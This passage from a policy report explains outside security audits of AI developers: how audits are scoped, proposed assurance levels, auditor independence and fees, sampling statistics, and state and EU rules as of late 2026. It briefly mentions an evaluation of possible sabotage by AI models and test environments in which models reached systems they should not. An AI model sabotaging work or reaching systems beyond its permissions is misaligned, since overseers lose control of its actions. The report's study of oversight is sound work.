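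The company sets the scope of both SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits. For SOC 2, its managers describe the system the auditor will examine, and they can leave out a supplier's controls. For ISO 27001, the company decides which departments and systems to include and gives reasons for any standard controls it omits. METR's Type I certificate covered one production platform, so it did not cover the personal server from which somebody stole a key. As under CMMC, a developer could get a clean result for one system without anyone checking the computers that hold its model weights.

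Brundage and colleagues warn that although conventional security auditing is mature and some leading developers pay for it, outsiders have done much less to examine the protection of model weights.

Both schemes can also turn into box-ticking. Staff who need a certificate have a reason to produce whatever the auditor asks for, such as a signed access review that nobody read. Brundage and colleagues warn that the same could happen with AI audits if the standards are too rigid, and that companies could shop around for a lenient auditor if the standards are too loose. They propose setting the goals of an audit but letting auditors choose their methods, and having a separate body inspect the auditors and withdraw the credentials of bad ones. The United States set up such a body for financial auditors after Enron's accounting scandal.

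### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rate how much confidence to place in an audit's conclusion, not how well the company performs. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's security is very poor.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
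| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | One AI system, tested through an API; some internal documents; a few key staff | Most of what the company says | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Several systems in more depth; samples of logs; records of decisions and incidents; staff from several departments | That the sampled areas are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone | $1 million or more |
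| AAL-3, high | Years | Any system, process or decision, including model weights and training data | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, tests of the hardware and surprise visits by several teams | Very little, mainly that nobody has invented an entirely new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

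The costs are rough estimates. Some of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI companies and would gain from more auditing, so cost figures from a buyer of audits would also be useful.

The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most for detecting ordinary lapses. An AAL-1 auditor reads what the company provides and largely believes it, so would probably not have discovered that nothing enforced xAI's rule on changes to Grok's instructions. An AAL-2 auditor would have asked to see the approvals for particular changes and might have found one missing. Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-2 audit to reveal sloppiness and basic failures of security controls in the areas examined. Such an audit would probably miss problems elsewhere and anything the company worked hard to hide.

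Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 the peak of current practice because most outside assessments don't reach that level. They found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had only the access ordinary users have, and they knew of no explicit outside assessment of a leading developer's safety and security culture. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on possible sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits. That review was about how models might behave, so it is little help as a precedent for checking who can copy the weights. METR's later work at OpenAI and Anthropic examined some records more closely, but it concerned particular incidents.

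Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for developers of advanced models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the frontier. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At those levels the auditor must consider that the company might be lying, for example by concealing a model it has trained. To rule that out, the auditor would have to account for how the company used its computing power, which is technically hard. AAL-4 would also require ways to check the chips for tampering. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues guessed that AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if serious investment began soon.

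An assessor looking for open storage buckets doesn't need most of these tools, because they are meant to catch deliberate deception. A careless company often doesn't know about its mistakes, so it can't hide them.

Staff shortages are a more immediate problem. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluations of advanced AI, and that METR has between 21 and 50 staff. Security is easier to staff than other parts of an audit, because a lead auditor can hire established penetration testers. Somebody still has to combine the results, since a tester who knows networks well may not recognise a valuable training method in a chat log. One suggestion is to train university researchers to do audits part-time. The American defence certification programme, CMMC, ran short of assessors even though it dealt with much more ordinary computer systems.

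### How findings expire

An audit report can be out of date by the time it appears. If a company makes 10,000 changes to its systems each year and the report appears 60 days after the audit ends, the company will have made about 1,600 changes in between. SOC 2 reports have the same weakness. After the period covered by a Type II report ends, companies often give customers a "bridge letter" saying that nothing important has changed, but customers have only the company's word for this.

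Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse when one of them fails. For example, an auditor might find that no storage bucket containing customer data is public. A program could check the settings every hour and suspend the finding if one of those buckets had been made public. Things that change slowly, such as how managers handle bad news, need a thorough review only once or twice a year, with an extra review after a new release or a serious incident.

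It is hard to decide which changes are big enough to suspend a certificate. Financial auditors have long experience judging how large an error must be before it misleads investors, but AI auditors have no agreed equivalent. Customers would soon ignore suspensions if every software update caused one. If only the company could report changes, it would have a reason to call them minor.

### Trusting the auditor with secrets and fees

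A security auditor collects information that a thief would want, including a list of weaknesses that the company hasn't repaired. An auditor who works for several developers holds such a list for each. The theft of METR's key shows that criminals attack organisations that evaluate AI.

As a precaution, the auditor can work at the company's offices, on the company's monitored machines, and take away only conclusions. The company can also divide the work so that no single auditor sees everything. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies discussing a merger already do something similar, by letting a separate "clean team" read confidential files that the negotiators can't see. Some software also lets an evaluator test a model without either side revealing its secrets to the other. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried it, but only on small systems not in live use.

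These precautions reduce the risk but don't remove it. For most security work the remaining risk seems worth taking, because an auditor can check who has permission to read the weights without having that permission. Developers already accept a similar risk when they hire penetration testers.

Payment is harder to fix. If the company chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor could lose next year's contract over a harsh report, even if this year's fee doesn't depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues cite the "rubber stamping" that they say occurred in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds the case of a firm that audits controls it helped design. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits, so she has an interest in strict entry rules that her own firm could meet. Her example is still sound, because few people are good at finding faults in their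 own designs.

Other professions often limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one client, typically to 10 or 15 percent. A firm that audited only six leading AI developers, for equal fees, would exceed either limit, because it would get about 17 percent of its income from each. A firm that charged $1 million for one audit would need more than $10 million in total fees to stay under 10 percent. Such limits would favour large accounting firms over small specialists, who may understand AI better.

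Insurers could pay auditors instead, since insurers lose money if an auditor misses a serious risk. A regulator could also choose auditors and pay them from a levy on developers. Brundage and colleagues found little evidence about how well these arrangements work and didn't recommend one. For now, an auditor can at least disclose who paid for the audit, what other work it does for the company, and whether the company could veto any part of the report.

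### A security assessment from start to finish

Suppose a developer with 800 staff hires an outside team for a four-month audit at roughly AAL-2. The audit covers the whole company except for any exclusions that the contract names and explains. The contract also lists the claims to check, such as "no more than 50 people can read the model weights". The team writes down what would count as a failure before it sees any results, so that nobody can lower the standard later. It also keeps the right to widen the scope. If the company refuses access without a good reason, the team reports the refusal and may draw an unfavourable conclusion from it.

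The company gives the audit team an inventory of its servers, storage, accounts, suppliers, test environments and copies of the weights. The team builds a second list from cloud bills, certificate logs and payments to suppliers. If the inventory has 2,000 systems and the second list has 2,140, the company has lost track of at least 140. This comparison takes little work, and it may be the most revealing part of the assessment, because a company can't secure systems it has forgotten.

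Next the team reads documents such as release checklists and incident logs, which show what the company meant to do and what it recorded. The team also asks for reports of earlier penetration tests, notes how long each repair took and looks for faults that came back.

In interviews, the audit team asks people to describe particular events. An engineer who was on call last month can explain what happened after the last serious alert, who could have stopped the affected work, and whether anyone did. The team talks to junior staff without their managers and asks different departments the same questions. Such interviews might have revealed the communication failure at OpenAI before the company restarted its hacking tests in July 2026.

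The team then checks configurations and access logs. It selects the systems itself, at random, because the company would tend to offer well-kept ones. For each system, it reads the actual settings instead of a document describing them. It also picks people who opened the weight files in the past three months and asks for the approval for each access. Finally, it takes a list of former employees and checks whether any of their accounts still work.

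The audit then moves to a live test that only a few managers know about. A red team might try to copy a decoy weight file. It could also make a storage bucket of invented customer records publicly accessible and time how long the security staff take to notice. If they take nine days, the company has a measured dwell time for that kind of lapse, a figure few published incident reports provide.

The company gets a right of reply before the report is final, so it can correct errors and supply evidence that the team missed. Brundage and colleagues suggest recording the company's objections and the auditor's answers, and sending unresolved disputes to arbitration. The company can also use this time to make repairs. That's desirable, but the report should still describe the original fault, because readers would otherwise think the company had found it unaided.

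The board receives the full report, and the public gets a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. The summary gives the scope, the assurance level and the conclusions. It could also safely include the sample sizes and the nine days.

### How many systems to check

A program with the right permissions can easily count some faults, for example by reading the settings of every storage bucket the company rents. Other checks need a person's judgment, such as whether an engineer had a good reason to open the weight files, so the auditor has to check a sample of cases.

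If a share p of the systems is faulty, the chance that a random sample of n systems contains no faulty ones is about (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one, the auditor needs (1 − p)ⁿ to be 0.05 or less, so n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). This means checking 59 systems if 5 percent are faulty, or 299 if 1 percent are. Dividing 3 by p gives roughly the same sample size.

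| Share of systems with a fault | Sample needed if the auditor spots every fault | Sample needed if the auditor spots 80% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 36 |
| 5% | 59 | 74 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,744 |

The formula assumes that the company has many more systems than the auditor checks. At a small company, the auditor can use a somewhat smaller sample. If the company has 200 systems and 10 are faulty, the auditor needs to check only 51.

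An auditor who checks a sample of 59 systems has at least a 95 percent chance of finding a faulty one if 5 percent or more of the company's systems are faulty. The auditor can still miss faults that are less common. If 40 of a company's 2,000 systems (2 percent) were faulty, there would be a 30 percent chance of a clean result.

Sampling works worst for finding a single serious fault, the kind that worries people most. If one of a company's 1,000 servers gives strangers access to the model weights, a sample of 299 has only a 30 percent chance of including it. The auditor would have to check 950 servers to have a 95 percent chance. It makes more sense to check every system that holds or can reach the weights, and sample the rest.

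Sampling from an inventory doesn't cover systems missing from it, however large the sample. An auditor could check all 2,000 listed systems at the imaginary developer and learn nothing about the 140 unlisted ones.

### The law in December 2026

No government inspector has yet examined an AI developer's security under any of the measures in this table. Illinois comes closest to requiring an inspection, but its audits don't start until 2028.

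| Measure | Status | Does it make anyone inspect security? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but linked to a binding law | The company has to check itself and arranges any outside review |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; first duties start in January 2027 | Yes, a yearly outside audit from 2028, as far as the company's framework covers security |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Law | No, they regulate auditors |
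| New York RAISE Act | Law; takes effect in January 2027 | No outside audit |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Only if the company keeps its promise and includes security in the scope |

**European Union.** Developers can sign the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, includes encrypting unreleased weights, limiting staff's unmonitored access to them, and protecting against insiders. The template exempts models that are less capable than one whose weights are already public, since anyone can download the better model. The Code also requires signatories to have outsiders evaluate their models if they can find qualified ones, but evaluating a model does not involve inspecting the company that stores it. Brundage and colleagues noted in January 2026 that Meta and Chinese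 developers had not signed.

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026, and it issued requests for information that month. Such a request can oblige a company to answer questions and hand over documents. The Commission can fine a company for false answers, which makes a request stronger than a voluntary questionnaire, but it still relies on the company's own account. The Act also lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Using that power to follow up a doubtful answer about security would come much closer to an inspection.

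Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. Its heaviest duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026), these companies must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they stop insiders and outsiders from altering or copying unreleased model weights. From 1 January 2028, they must also hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance.

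The auditor measures each company largely against its own promises, so a company with a vague framework will find the audit easier to pass. The law, like California's SB 53, is about catastrophic risk, so an audit could reasonably ignore ordinary exposures.

It is unclear how much of each audit Illinois officials will see. National Law Review's *Client Alert- Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) says that the state's emergency agency and attorney general receive full audit reports, while Hunton's account suggests that they receive summarised and redacted ones. Officials would find it much harder to spot a lenient audit if they saw only a summary.

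The fines are small for companies of this size, at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, 2026). For the smallest company the audit rule covers, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue, and it is about what an AAL-2 audit might cost. The published reports may put more pressure on companies than the fines do. From January 2027, companies also face penalties for materially false statements about whether they follow their frameworks.

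TechNet, an association of technology executives, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the Illinois House, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the work, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. Bramwell (2026), in *Column*, relays the opposite view, that the law describes a profession that does not exist. Didech's claim is more plausible for security than for the rest of the audit, because many firms can check who has access to a file but very few have experience judging whether a model could help someone cause a catastrophe.

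The audits may also never start. Mondaq's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois enacted the law despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers. However, OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill.

California has started by regulating AI auditors. SB 813, which became law on 9 September 2026 according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to convene groups that will set standards for "independent verification organizations". AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bans anyone who isn't on it from offering or carrying out an AI audit, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor.

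The standards could still help if other states or customers rely on them, but much depends on how the groups define an audit. An earlier version of SB 813, analysed by the California State Assembly, defined a "covered audit" as an audit of an AI system or model. If the final standards follow that definition, a registered auditor could meet them without looking at the company's servers. Virginia's legislature has only asked a commission to recommend how to license auditors.

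New York's RAISE Act, like California's SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Latham & Watkins found nothing in either law comparable to Illinois's audit requirement, so the two laws mostly add penalties for developers that break their published promises.

**The White House accord.** On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary agreement on what it calls "super intelligence". It has four layers of oversight, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes as controls on the models, an internal team that tests those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The committee hears from the internal team and the auditor, and makes sure the company fixes what they find. This is sensible, because managers responsible for a fault may find it easy to ignore an auditor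 who reports only to them.

As Business Standard describes them, though, the controls mostly concern what models might do, such as helping to make weapons or hacking into other systems. An auditor could test these without checking who can copy the model weights. The test environments that failed in 2026 would probably be in scope, since the accord asks companies to keep their models out of systems they aren't supposed to reach.

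The accord also doesn't define who counts as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai points out that two developers could both keep the promise with audits of very different quality. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, so they could write the rules for their own audits.
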